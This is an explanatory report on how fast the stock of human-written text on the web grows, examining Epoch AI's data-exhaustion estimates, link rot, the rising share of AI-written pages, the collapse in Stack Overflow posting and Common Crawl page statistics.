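# How fast the stock of human-written text online grows

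## What is being counted, and what does it mean for it to grow?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people have written and put on the public internet. Developers have trained successive models on more and more of this text, but people can write only a limited amount. Forecasters of AI progress therefore want to know how much human text there is and whether it is growing as fast as developers' use of it.

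Much of the debate rests on two papers by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The October 2022 paper starts from population and internet use, and the June 2024 paper starts from the size of the web. Epoch posted the later paper as a new version of the earlier one, under the same entry on a preprint server, so a citation of "the Epoch paper" can refer to either of two rather different analyses.

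Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a token averages about 0.8 of an English word, so a 1,000-word article is about 1,250 tokens. The stock is all the text of a given kind that exists at one moment, measured in words or tokens, and the flow is the text that people add in one year. The stock of text on pages that search engines index is hundreds of trillions of tokens. Counting in tokens instead of words changes the number for the stock but not its growth rate, as long as the conversion factor stays the same.

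### Additions and losses

Text also disappears, so the growth of a stock depends on losses as well as on new writing. The net growth rate is

$$\text{net growth rate} = \frac{\text{text added in the year} - \text{text lost in the year}}{\text{stock at the start of the year}}$$

On the web, much of the loss is link rot, the disappearance of pages from their addresses. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, measured it with pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly samples the public web and is the main source of open training datasets. They drew about 90,000 pages from each year between 2013 and 2023 and tried to open them in October 2023. They found that 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, along with 22% of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023.

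A loss of 38% over ten years is a little under 5% a year, which is probably too low for the formula. Fragile pages disappear first, so the average yearly loss over a decade is lower than the loss in the first year after sampling. Pages from the 2022 sample, about a year and a half old when checked, had lost 15%. Together with the 8% for 2023, this suggests a loss of something like a tenth of pages in the first year, if Common Crawl's samples resemble the standing web. These figures miss some losses, because the researchers counted only definite error codes and treated completely rewritten pages as still present. They also count as lost some text that has presumably just moved to a new address.

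If a tenth of the stock disappears every year, writers have to add the same amount to keep it level. This replacement of old pages by new ones is called churn, and a web with a lot of churn can have many new pages every year without growing.

### How a stock grows when nobody writes more

If people write 100 units of text every year and none of it disappears, the stock reaches 1,000 units after ten years. The next year's 100 units increase it by 10%, even though people are writing no more than before. After twenty years, the same yearly output increases the stock by only 5%, and after fifty years by 2%, because the stock is larger.

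The number of writers can rise because the population grows or because internet penetration, the share of the population that uses the internet, rises. If the number of writers rises by 2% a year and each person writes about 1% more every year, the amount written per year grows by about 3%. The stock grows at a different rate, which depends on how much text already exists.

| Assumption | Stock growth after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | In the long run |
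|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant writing, no losses | 10% | 5% | 2% | falls towards 0% |
| Yearly writing grows 3%, no losses | 11.7% | 6.7% | 3.9% | falls towards 3% |
| Constant writing, 5% of the stock disappears each year | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | falls towards 0% |

After ten years in the same imaginary world, the number of writers is growing 2% a year, yearly writing 3% and the accumulated stock 11.7%. A forecaster who used the growth rate of writers for the stock would be too low by a factor of almost six. After fifty years the factor is only about two, because the stock's growth rate falls toward that of yearly writing. If text also disappears, the same forecast can be too high. For example, if people write 100 units every year and 5% of the stock is lost each year, the stock levels off at 2,000 units, where losses equal new writing. Even modest growth in the number of writers would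 then be faster than the growth of the stock.

### Which text belongs to the stock

All of this depends on deciding which text to count, which is hard for the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can list all the pages of the web at any given moment. Researchers therefore need a stand-in. One is the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, which the 2024 paper approximates by Google's index. Another is Common Crawl, which is smaller but open to anyone.

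Neither covers the whole web, which also includes text on closed platforms and other pages that search engines cannot reach. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media. These omissions can affect growth as well as size. If a blogger switches to a closed group and writes just as much there, less new text enters the indexed web, even though the whole web grows by the same amount. Epoch AI leaves private messages out of its estimate of public text because it expects legal problems to keep developers from using them at scale and because competing companies hold them.

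Page counts are also a poor measure of text. Visokay and colleagues examined 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026, averaging 2.74 billion page captures each. Only 58% of captures yielded at least 500 characters of main text. The rest were largely login screens, navigation pages and the like. Among the captures with enough text, the share with 300 words or more rose from 49% to 54% over the period. The amount of text can therefore grow even when the number of pages doesn't.

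The answer also depends on whether text must still be online to count. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), a study by the non-profit Internet Archive, looked up 5.4 million web addresses in the Wayback Machine, the Archive's public collection of saved pages. The addresses came from the link-rot study by Chapekis and colleagues, which included links from news, government and Wikipedia pages. About a quarter of the addresses were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of most of those. Only one in ten of all the addresses was both dead and missing from the Wayback Machine. The share lost is probably higher for the web at large, because much of the sample came from Common Crawl, whose recent data the Wayback Machine has taken in.

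The collection passed one trillion pages in October 2025, according to the Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). In the toy case with constant writing, a complete archive that never deletes anything would still be growing 2% a year after fifty years, while a standing web that loses 5% a year would be growing 0.4% from the same writing.

### Human text and AI-written text

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing part of the flow has been AI-written. Here that means text that a language model generated or substantially edited, as far as detectors can tell. Published figures vary, partly because some describe the stock and others the flow. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives both for English-language pages in Common Crawl. In July 2026, 10% of all pages in the sample showed significant signs of AI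 authorship, as did more than a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. The overall share is lower because the stock still consists largely of pages that predate ChatGPT.

The figure for newer pages is the less reliable of the two because it depends on pages that carry a publication date in their code. Only 10% to 15% of pages do, according to the method note by Pew Research Center, which ran the study, and they are not a random sample of the web. Still, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled English-language pages from the Wayback Machine by the date of first capture, and by mid-2025 a detector classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

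Researchers agree less about the stock. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of all pages and 33% of English pages contained AI-written text in August 2026. The English figure is about three times Pew's. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram. The Pew team reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages, corrected for false alarms and missed cases, and weighted their results to match the whole crawl. It isn't clear how much of the gap these differences explain. For now, the human share of existing English web pages could be anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths.

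This matters a lot for growth. Suppose that in year eleven of the toy case, when the stock is 1,000 units of human text, models write 35 of the 100 new units. All text together still grows 10%, but human text grows only 6.5%. (The 35% that Dolezal and colleagues found is a share of websites rather than of words, so it cannot go straight into such a calculation.)

The hard case is a human draft that a model has edited. *MixDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting such edits, treats editing as a matter of degree, from minor grammar correction to substantial rewriting. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measure the degree with an "edit ratio". This is the minimum number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. Untouched human text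 scores 0, and they assign 1 to fully generated text.

They then had three models edit 1,000 human documents in many ways, producing about 273,000 edited texts, and compared these with human and fully generated texts on 14 measurable features of style. A simple classifier using these features told generated text from human text with more than 90% accuracy in nearly every setting. Generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text and spreads its words more evenly. Edited text does not show this pattern, and the features were much less useful for telling it from unedited human writing. Neural network detectors were better at spotting edits, but a detector that works well on generated text may still miss a lot of edited text.

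Even a perfect detector would leave open how to count edited text. A 1,000-word draft with an edit ratio of 0.3 could count as 700 words of human text, or as either 1,000 words or none under a yes-or-no rule. The headline figures above all use a yes-or-no rule and put generated and edited pages in one class. Under such a rule, the flow of human text could drop sharply if everyone began using a model to thoroughly polish their drafts, even though the same people would be writing about the same things.

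### Usable text and text that developers may collect

Developers filter raw web data before training a model on it, because sources such as Common Crawl are full of duplicate pages, stray code and unwanted content. They can also train a model on the same text several times. Epoch AI adjusts for both in what it calls the effective stock, which excludes low-quality text and counts useful repetition. If a raw stock of 1,000 units contains 200 units of good text, and developers can usefully train a model on each of them four times, the effective stock is 800 units. The effective stock matters most for forecasts, because the full-use date is the year in which the largest training dataset would equal it.

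As long as the filter and the number of repetitions stay the same, the effective stock grows exactly as fast as the text that passes the filter. When researchers revise either one, the estimate jumps even if nobody has written anything new. Epoch AI raised its estimate of the usable stock between its 2022 and 2024 papers because of two research findings. Carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections such as books and scientific papers, and models can be trained on the same data several times without much harm. The ratio of the 2024 figure to the 2022 figure therefore doesn't measure growth, since it includes the effect of these revisions.

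Website owners can also block crawlers from good text that is online. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) describes how newspapers, including The New York Times and The Guardian, block the Archive because they fear AI companies will take training data from its copies. Tori Noble, also writing for Techdirt in June 2026, reports that website operators increasingly say they must lock out bots that gather public pages for AI. She finds many of their worries understandable, since AI bots can slow a site down or knock it offline. Each block reduces the text that developers may collect without changing how much people can read, so the collectable stock can shrink in a year when the indexed web grows.

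How much text remains depends on how strict one is about permission to use it. The Common Pile, a training dataset of only public-domain and openly licensed text, holds 8 terabytes, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. At four to five characters per token, that is roughly two trillion tokens, probably no more than one or two percent of the text on the indexed web.

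## How fast does the stock grow if it follows the number of people online?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, the earlier of Epoch AI's two papers, estimated how much text people put online by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{text written in a year} = \text{population} \times \text{internet penetration} \times \text{words per user}$$

The estimate of how many people will be online combines United Nations population projections with an S-curve fitted to past internet penetration. The curve rises slowly at first, fastest at its midpoint, and slowly again as it nears its ceiling, here 100% of the population. The average user is assumed to write the same amount every year, somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 words. The stock is the sum of all past years' writing.

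The range for words per user is a rough guess. To support it, Villalobos and colleagues note that a professional writer can finish a 100,000-word book in half a year, and that five ten-word text messages a day add up to almost 20,000 words a year. But text messages are private, so a typical user may add much less to the public web. In the 2024 version of the paper, they estimate that the average Facebook user makes one post and five comments a month, or about 1,800 words a year by their token counts.

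None of this affects the growth rate. If every user had written twice as much in every year, the flow and the stock would both be twice as large, and their ratio would be the same. The number of words per user affects the growth rate only if it changes over time.

### The growth rates in the 2022 paper

The 2022 paper combines this model with several other ways of counting. For recorded speech, Villalobos and colleagues assume that each person speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that digital devices capture between 0.5% and 50% of them. This stock grows 5.2% a year. For popular platforms, they add up tweets, blog posts and speech on YouTube, assume that these make up 5% to 40% of the internet, and scale the total to other years by the number of internet users. This stock grows 8.14% a year, the same rate as in the internet-user model. The rates match because both sub-models follow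 the same curve of internet users, so neither independently confirms the other.

All the sub-models together give growth of 7.15% a year, with a 90% interval from 6.41% to 17.49%. The interval is lopsided, presumably because a sub-model based on Common Crawl gives much faster growth than the others.

The figure for recorded speech depends heavily on when the stock begins to accumulate. World population was growing only about 1% a year in 2022. But if each person had recorded the same number of words every year since 2000, the stock would have been growing by about 5% a year. If they had started in 1980, it would have been growing by about 3%.

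Villalobos and colleagues treat high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and code, separately. They assume that its production has long grown with the world economy, at 4% to 5% a year, which means the stock grows at the same rate. The evidence for this rate is thin. For books, they assume the growth rate instead of measuring it. They start from an estimate of one million titles in 1996 and add 4% a year to reach 2.6 million, a number they say they don't trust.

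### Why the rate falls

Villalobos and colleagues expected the growth of general text to fall to about 1% a year by 2100. The derivation below tests this using the S-curve in the 2024 version of their paper, which has a midpoint in 2016 and a scale parameter of 0.15. Neither version contains the derivation or its results.

Suppose that population is constant. Let $u = 0.15 \times (\text{year} - 2016)$, and let $s(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ be the logistic function, which gives internet penetration. Yearly writing is then proportional to $s(u)$. Summing it over all past years gives a stock proportional to $\ln(1+e^u)/0.15$. Dividing the flow by the stock gives

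$$\text{growth of the stock} = \frac{0.15\, s(u)}{\ln(1+e^{u})}$$

The number of users grows at a different rate, $0.15 \times (1 - s(u))$.

| Year | Internet penetration on the curve | Growth in users | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| 2022 | 71% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 2026 | 82% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| 2050 | 99% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| 2100 | almost 100% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

In 2026 the stock grows more than twice as fast as the number of users, because the stock still holds only about 14 years' worth of writing at the current pace.

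Once nearly everyone is online, $\ln(1+e^u)$ is almost equal to $u$, and the formula reduces to one divided by the number of years since 2016. The stock then grows as if all users had come online together in 2016 and written the same amount every year since. By 2100 they would have written for 84 years, so one more year adds 1.2%, close to the paper's 1%.

Steady population growth of 1% a year would raise these figures a little, to about 9.3% for 2022 and about 7.9% for 2026. The 2022 figure is somewhat above the paper's 8.14%, but a slightly flatter S-curve would remove the difference.

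The model doesn't include losses of text, which would slow growth. If 5% of the stock disappeared every year, growth in 2026 would be about 6.1% instead of 7.2%, and growth in 2050 about 1.4% instead of 2.9%. The difference in 2026 is much smaller than five percentage points because past losses would also have made the stock smaller, so new writing would be a larger share of it.

If high-quality text keeps growing at the forecast 4% to 5% while growth in general text slows, it will grow faster than general text from around 2040. That can't continue forever, because high-quality text is part of all text. Either people will have to write more per person, or the growth rate of high-quality text will have to fall.

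### The test on Reddit

Villalobos and colleagues tested the shape of their model on monthly submissions to Reddit. They fitted an exponential curve, an S-curve, and the product of the two. The exponential curve could not reproduce the slowdown in Reddit's growth, and the S-curve flattened out completely while Reddit was still growing. The product fitted best, and it resembles their model, which multiplies a growing population by an S-curve for the share of people online.

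This is fairly weak support. A combined curve has more adjustable parameters than either of its parts, so it should fit at least as well in any case. Reddit's growth also depends on how popular Reddit is, and its users may not be a fixed share of everyone online. The 2024 version says Reddit's posts and comments have grown close to linearly since 2011, which many curves could match. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that the data cover too short a period to show the effect of slowing population growth.

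More importantly, the test counts submissions without relating them to the number of Reddit users or the length of posts. It therefore can't show whether the number of words per user is constant, which is the assumption that most needs testing.

### The 2024 estimate for the whole web

The 2024 version keeps the population model as a cross-check on an estimate from web pages. Villalobos and colleagues use user statistics for large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. With about 5.8 billion people online, this is 25,000 to 69,000 words per user, which is within the range from 2022. They scale this amount to other years by the number of users and add up the years to get a stock of 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, with a 95% interval from 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion.

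Dividing the yearly flow by the central estimate of the stock gives growth of 6% to 16%. That range is wider than the model allows, because a larger flow in 2024 also means a larger flow in every earlier year, and so a larger stock. Dividing the low flow by the low stock gives 9.5%, and dividing the high flow by the high stock gives 9.6%. The formula above gives 7.9% for 2024, or about 8.6% with population growth, so the two versions of the model roughly agree.

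The size of the stock is much less certain than its growth. To estimate how much text is on closed platforms, Villalobos and colleagues divided the amount of text on one platform by that platform's share of web traffic. Facebook has about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, which implies a total of around 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation for Reddit gives only 140 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues expect such estimates to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

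### Has internet use followed the S-curve?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, published its latest count in November 2026. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, up from 6.1 billion and 74% in 2025. The curve in the 2024 version would put the share of people online at 82% by now, which is clearly too high.

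The 2022 version put the S-curve's midpoint in 2018, not 2016 as in the 2024 version. With the same scale parameter, the 2018 midpoint gives 71% of people online in 2024, 74% in 2025 and 77% in 2026. ITU's figures for those years are 71%, 74% and 76%, so the S-curve fits well when it runs about two years later than the 2024 version assumed. The delay makes the stock slightly younger, which raises its growth in 2026 from 7.2% to 7.9%, before population growth.

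The number of users has grown at about the expected pace too. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) reports growth of 2.9% in 2024 and 3.3% in 2025, and the rounded totals for 2025 and 2026 also suggest about 3%. The 2025 total used here is the revised one. ITU first estimated 6 billion, and measuring growth from that figure to the 2026 total of 6.3 billion would give 5%, much of it due to the revision.

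These statistics count people who may never write anything. Our World in Data's *Share of individuals using the internet* (2026) gives ITU's definition of a user as anyone who has gone online from any device in the past three months, so someone who only watches videos counts as much as someone who writes a daily blog.

People who have yet to come online may also differ from current users. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries, so much of the remaining growth has to come from poorer countries. Mobile subscribers in low-income countries use about a sixth as much data as those in high-income countries. Data use is a poor measure of writing, but if newcomers also write less, the average number of words per user will fall as more people come online.

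### Does each user still write as much?

To support the assumption that each internet user writes a constant amount, Villalobos and colleagues cite data showing that tweets per Twitter user stayed roughly the same up to 2020. But they also say that Twitter had about the same number of users for 12 years. If both are right, the total number of tweets stayed roughly flat while the number of people online rose, so tweets per internet user fell. They say Facebook's user base was also roughly stable for a decade. People may have written on newer platforms instead, but figures for Twitter and Facebook can't show whether they did.

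Wikipedia is a similar case. Villalobos and colleagues report that its number of pages grows 2.6% a year, not far from the growth in internet users, and count this as evidence against a large rise in output per person. But 2.6% is the growth in the total number of pages, and output per person depends on how many are added each year. Wikipedia was about 22 years old at the time, so if it had added the same number of pages every year, the total would have been growing about 4.5% a year. At 2.6%, it was adding only a little more than half as many pages a year as its historical average, even though far more people were online than in its early years. Articles also get longer, so this doesn't prove that people write less for Wikipedia, but it is hardly evidence that each internet user contributes as much as before.

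The largest known decline is on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, then to about 40,000 in the six months after the release of ChatGPT.

To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, who could not officially use ChatGPT. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was still bad at. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The true effect may be larger, because some people on the comparison sites presumably used ChatGPT too.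 *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* gives a similar estimate for questions alone, a decline of 28% by May 2023.

The fall has since become almost total. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals from the site's public database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
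| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

The counts depend on the date of the query, because the database leaves out deleted questions. For December 2024, PPC Land gives a count of 17,938 questions, while *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566. The decline is very large by either count. ChatGPT is probably not the only cause, since the site had a reputation for hostile moderation and was already shrinking before 2022.

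It is less clear what kind of writing has disappeared. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) finds that almost all of the drop in easy questions between 2020 and 2025 was in topics that Stack Overflow already covered extensively. Difficult questions became more common, presumably as a share of the total. This suggests that people mainly stopped asking questions a model could already answer. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among novices and experts, and no significant change in how users rated the posts. Their data end in mid-2023, so the pattern may have changed later.

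Stack Overflow is too small to have much effect on the growth of the whole stock. Its roughly 60 million questions and answers would total 30 billion tokens even at 500 tokens each, or about a hundred-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole web. Its decline still matters because it reduces the supply of good technical text and may be a sign of what will happen elsewhere.

So far, this decline hasn't happened everywhere. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also studied Reddit groups for software developers. According to Boston University's summary (2025), they found no evidence of decline there and suggest that social ties between members protect a community. People who visit a site partly to socialize have less reason to leave when a chatbot can answer their questions. If this is right, Stack Overflow is a poor guide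 to sites where people mostly talk to each other.

Some of the writing that used to appear on public sites now happens in private. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow still types out the question, but it goes to a company's servers instead of the public web. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem* suggests that experts may move to closed channels such as Slack and Discord, but doesn't measure how many have. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta's messaging apps alone carried 165 trillion tokens in 2020, almost as much as their low estimate for all text uploaded in 2024.

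Video has also taken up much of people's time online. ITU reports that traffic has grown 16% a year on fixed networks and 19% on mobile networks since 2021, several times as fast as the number of users. Most traffic comes from people consuming content, so its growth doesn't mean they write more. Transcribing videos would replace little of any lost writing. In the 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 0.13 to 1.3 trillion words of speech are uploaded to YouTube each year, compared with 2 to 20 trillion words of tweets.

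A fall in public writing per user lowers the growth rate immediately and in the same proportion. If users wrote a quarter less in public in 2026 than the model assumes, the 7.2% in the table would become 5.4%, and if they wrote half as much, it would become 3.6%. Studies of single platforms can't show which of these rates is closer to the truth for the whole web.

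## How fast does it grow if it is measured from web pages?

Counting internet users leaves open how much each of them still writes in public. The main estimate in the 2024 paper avoids this problem by starting from web pages. Villalobos and colleagues calculate the text on the indexed web as

$$\text{tokens} = \text{pages} \times \text{bytes per page} \times \text{tokens per byte} \times (1+g)^{\text{years since 2024}}$$

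where $g$ is the yearly growth rate. They estimate that Google's index holds 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of text each. At four bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. Their median is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It is probably higher than the simple product because they combine probability distributions, some of them lopsided, instead of single numbers.

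The estimate assumes that the stock grows at a rate $g$ of between 0% and 10% a year. Starting from the median, the stock in 2030 would be 510 trillion tokens with no growth, about 680 trillion with 5% growth and about 900 trillion with 10%. Over a few years, the growth rate matters much less than the current size of the stock, which is uncertain by a factor of 16.

### Where the range of 0% to 10% comes from

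Nobody has measured this growth rate directly, but Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from several related trends. The amount of text per page rises by 2% to 4% a year, and so does the number of internet users. If the number of pages rose in step with users, the total amount of text would grow by 4% to 8% a year. Internet traffic grew much faster, by 24% in 2016, but most traffic is video, so this figure is at best an upper limit.

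Other evidence points to slower growth. Most of the cited studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year, and Google's index shows no upward trend.

No fixed rule combines these trends into a range of 0% to 10%, so the range is best read as an informed guess. The number of users can grow at a very different rate from the number of pages, as the people-based model shows. Link rot alone could also take growth outside the range. If people add new pages equal to 10% of the stock every year, losing 2% of the stock to link rot leaves growth of 8%, but losing 16% leaves a decline of 6%. The range excludes any decline, although the evidence doesn't rule one out.

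### What Google's index shows

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the index with a method that van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder published in 2016. They measured how common different words are in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. They then picked 100 "pivot words", ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one in a thousand RefinedWeb pages and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

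Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages, a mean of 330 billion, and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. If RefinedWeb contains too much English, the true number could be up to 2.25 times as high.

This method is too noisy to detect growth of a few percent a year. For the same search, Google's interface for programmers reports about twice as many results as its website. Villalobos and colleagues checked whether changes in vocabulary would distort comparisons over time. Using word frequencies from different years between 2013 and 2021 changed their estimate by less than 10%, which they consider small. But 10% over eight years is a little over 1% a year, which matters when trying to tell whether the index grows by 0% or 3% a year.

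Comparing the two Epoch AI papers also doesn't show how fast the web grew. The 2022 paper estimated the indexed web at tens of billions of pages and the 2024 paper at 250 billion, but much of this increase comes from switching to the programmers' interface.

When van den Bosch and colleagues tracked the index over nine years, its size moved up and down around a stable average. Villalobos and colleagues find this surprising, since the number of users kept growing, and they offer three possible explanations:

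- Link rot may remove pages about as fast as people add them. In that case the stock of pages really is flat, with a lot of churn.
- Google may keep its index within a fixed size for economic or engineering reasons and drop the least valuable pages. The index then reveals little about the growth of the web, although the text that search engines list would still be limited.
- Google and Common Crawl may both miss much of the non-Western web, where most of the recent growth in users has taken place.

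It isn't clear which of these is right. If the number of indexed pages is flat and text per page grows by 2% to 4% a year, the indexed stock grows at the same rate, which is in the lower half of Epoch AI's range.

### Why new pages in Common Crawl don't prove growth

Common Crawl seems to offer a more direct measure, because it reports how many addresses in each crawl it had never visited before. The figures below come from Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and the matching announcements for December 2025, June 2026 and August 2026. The last column is the size of the compressed text files divided by the number of pages.

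| Crawl | Pages | New addresses | Share new | Compressed text per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.61 billion | 747 million | 29% | 3.1 kB |
| December 2025 | 2.16 billion | 783 million | 36% | 3.3 kB |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 479 million | 23% | 3.0 kB |
| August 2026 | 2.14 billion | 700 million | 33% | 3.0 kB |

If the web really grew by a quarter every month, it would be more than ten times as large after a year. But according to Common Crawl's blog, the October 2026 crawl had 2.16 billion pages, 17% fewer than a year earlier. This drop doesn't show that the web shrank, because Common Crawl's statistics page attributes changes in crawl size to the number of starting addresses, the schedule for revisiting pages and operating problems. Text per page shows no clear rise over ten months, but that is too short a period to test for a trend of 2% to 4% a year.

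These statistics count an address as new if the crawler hasn't visited it before, even if the page is many years old. By Villalobos and colleagues' count, Common Crawl had collected 75 billion different addresses, compared with 250 billion pages in Google's index. If all 75 billion were in the index and nobody ever created another page, 70% of pages picked at random from the index would still be new to the crawler.

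The real crawler estimates how often each page changes, rather than picking pages at random, and returns less and less often to those that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). This leaves more room for newly discovered pages and those that change often.

The Common Crawl sub-model in the 2022 paper, which gave growth of 16.68% a year, has a related problem. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that about half of the text in each monthly crawl was new, and derived an inflow of 8 trillion to 44 trillion words a year. The growth rate is almost exactly one sixth, which is what a constant inflow gives after six years, so it probably reflects the assumed age of the archive. If the inflow had stayed the same, growth would have fallen to about 10% by now.

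### A web of constant size with many new pages

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, work out how many new pages a crawler finds if the web never grows. The three are engineers at Common Crawl. They treat the web as an urn with a fixed number of pages. In each round, the crawler samples a share $c$ of the pages. A share $\alpha$ of all pages then survives, and brand-new pages replace the rest. After many rounds, the share of each crawl that is new to the crawler settles at

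$$\text{share new} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha(1-c)}$$

Suppose that 95% of pages survive each round and the crawler samples 30%. In an urn of 100 pages, 5 are new each round. The crawler finds about 90% of these before they disappear, or 4.5 per round. Each crawl contains 30 pages, so about 15% of them are pages the crawler has not seen before, even though the urn always holds 100 pages.

These inputs are only an illustration. When Paris and colleagues fitted the model to Common Crawl's data for 2020 to 2025, a single survival rate didn't work. They got a better fit by dividing the urn into a permanent core, which the crawler visits every time, and a changing remainder. The core was about 40% of domains, and each crawl covered about 78% of the others. These values can't go into the formula for pages because they describe whole domains, which are much easier to cover than all of their pages.

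For individual pages, the best data come from the websites of German universities. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) compares 15 crawls of about 150 university sites made between 2013 and 2021. Each crawl stopped after roughly 100 million records. The overlap between two crawls fell by about 27% for each year between them. Extrapolated to two crawls made at the same time, the overlap is 46%, which under the urn model is the share of all reachable pages that one crawl covers. The sites would then have had a little over 200 million reachable pages, half of which were replaced every 2.2 years. When the Common Crawl engineers refitted similar data with a model that allows for a core of permanent pages, that core was only 6% of pages.

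A turnover of 27% is well above the usual estimates of link rot. One reason may be that a page also counts as gone if the university moves it to a new address or stops linking to it.

If the number of pages had risen, these fixed-size crawls would have covered a shrinking share of them. Estimated coverage rose instead, so either the crawler became more efficient or the number of pages fell. University sites are a small and unusual part of the web, but they show that turnover can be very high without any sign of growth.

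### How old are the pages in a crawl?

Another rough check uses the Pew study of AI-written text, for which Bestvater and colleagues sampled 490,000 pages from 49 crawls. It relies on the study's AI-written shares for July 2026, which were 10% of all pages and 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT's release.

Pages from before ChatGPT should contain almost no AI-written text. If 35% of newer pages contain it, newer pages have to make up about 29% of all pages for the overall share to be 10%. The other 71% are at least 3.6 years old. If no older pages had disappeared since then, the stock would have grown by 40%, or just under 10% a year. If 5% of pages had disappeared each year, it would have grown by about 4% a year, and if 10% had, it would have shrunk by about 1% a year.

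This calculation, which is not in the Pew study, has two main weaknesses. Pages with a publication date may contain more AI-written text than other new pages. If so, new pages make up more than 29% of the crawl, and growth is faster than calculated. The crawler also prefers fresh pages, which makes the growth estimate too high. The detector misses some AI text, but this matters less because it should miss a similar proportion in both of Pew's figures. The result fits Epoch AI's range, but it makes the upper end look unlikely unless link rot is very low.

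### Why estimates of AI-written text differ

All of these growth rates include AI-written pages. Working out how fast human text alone grows requires knowing how quickly the AI share is rising, and the two largest studies give conflicting estimates. Visokay and colleagues examined 5.1 million pages and estimate that the AI share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, then by 8.1 points a year from January 2025 until it reached 24% in August 2026.

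Pew's restriction to English makes the disagreement larger, because Visokay and colleagues' estimate is highest for English-only pages, at 33%, compared with 20% for pages that mix English with another language and 17% for pages with no English. If Pew's sample included mixed pages, the figure to compare with its 10% is about 28%.

Part of the gap comes from detector errors, which Pew didn't correct for. The share of pages that a detector flags is

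$$\text{flagged} = \text{AI share} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{AI share}) \times \text{false alarm rate}$$

where sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that the detector catches. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages in crawls from before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues put its sensitivity to fully generated English text at about 73%. With these values, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%.

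The choice of pages probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues left out the 42% of captures with too little main text, while Pew describes no such minimum. If 42% of Pew's pages were also that short and the detector flagged none of them, Pew's 13% would rise to 22% when counting only the longer pages. Weighting should explain little of the difference, because Pew drew a simple random sample, and Visokay and colleagues used weights mainly to correct for sampling more pages from prominent sites.

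Under these generous assumptions, the gap narrows to 22% versus 28%. The remaining difference may come from how each team extracted the text and set the detector's threshold. Visokay and colleagues' setup wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, a far higher rate than Pew's. On bilingual pages the rate was 28.5%, so their estimate for those pages depends heavily on the correction.

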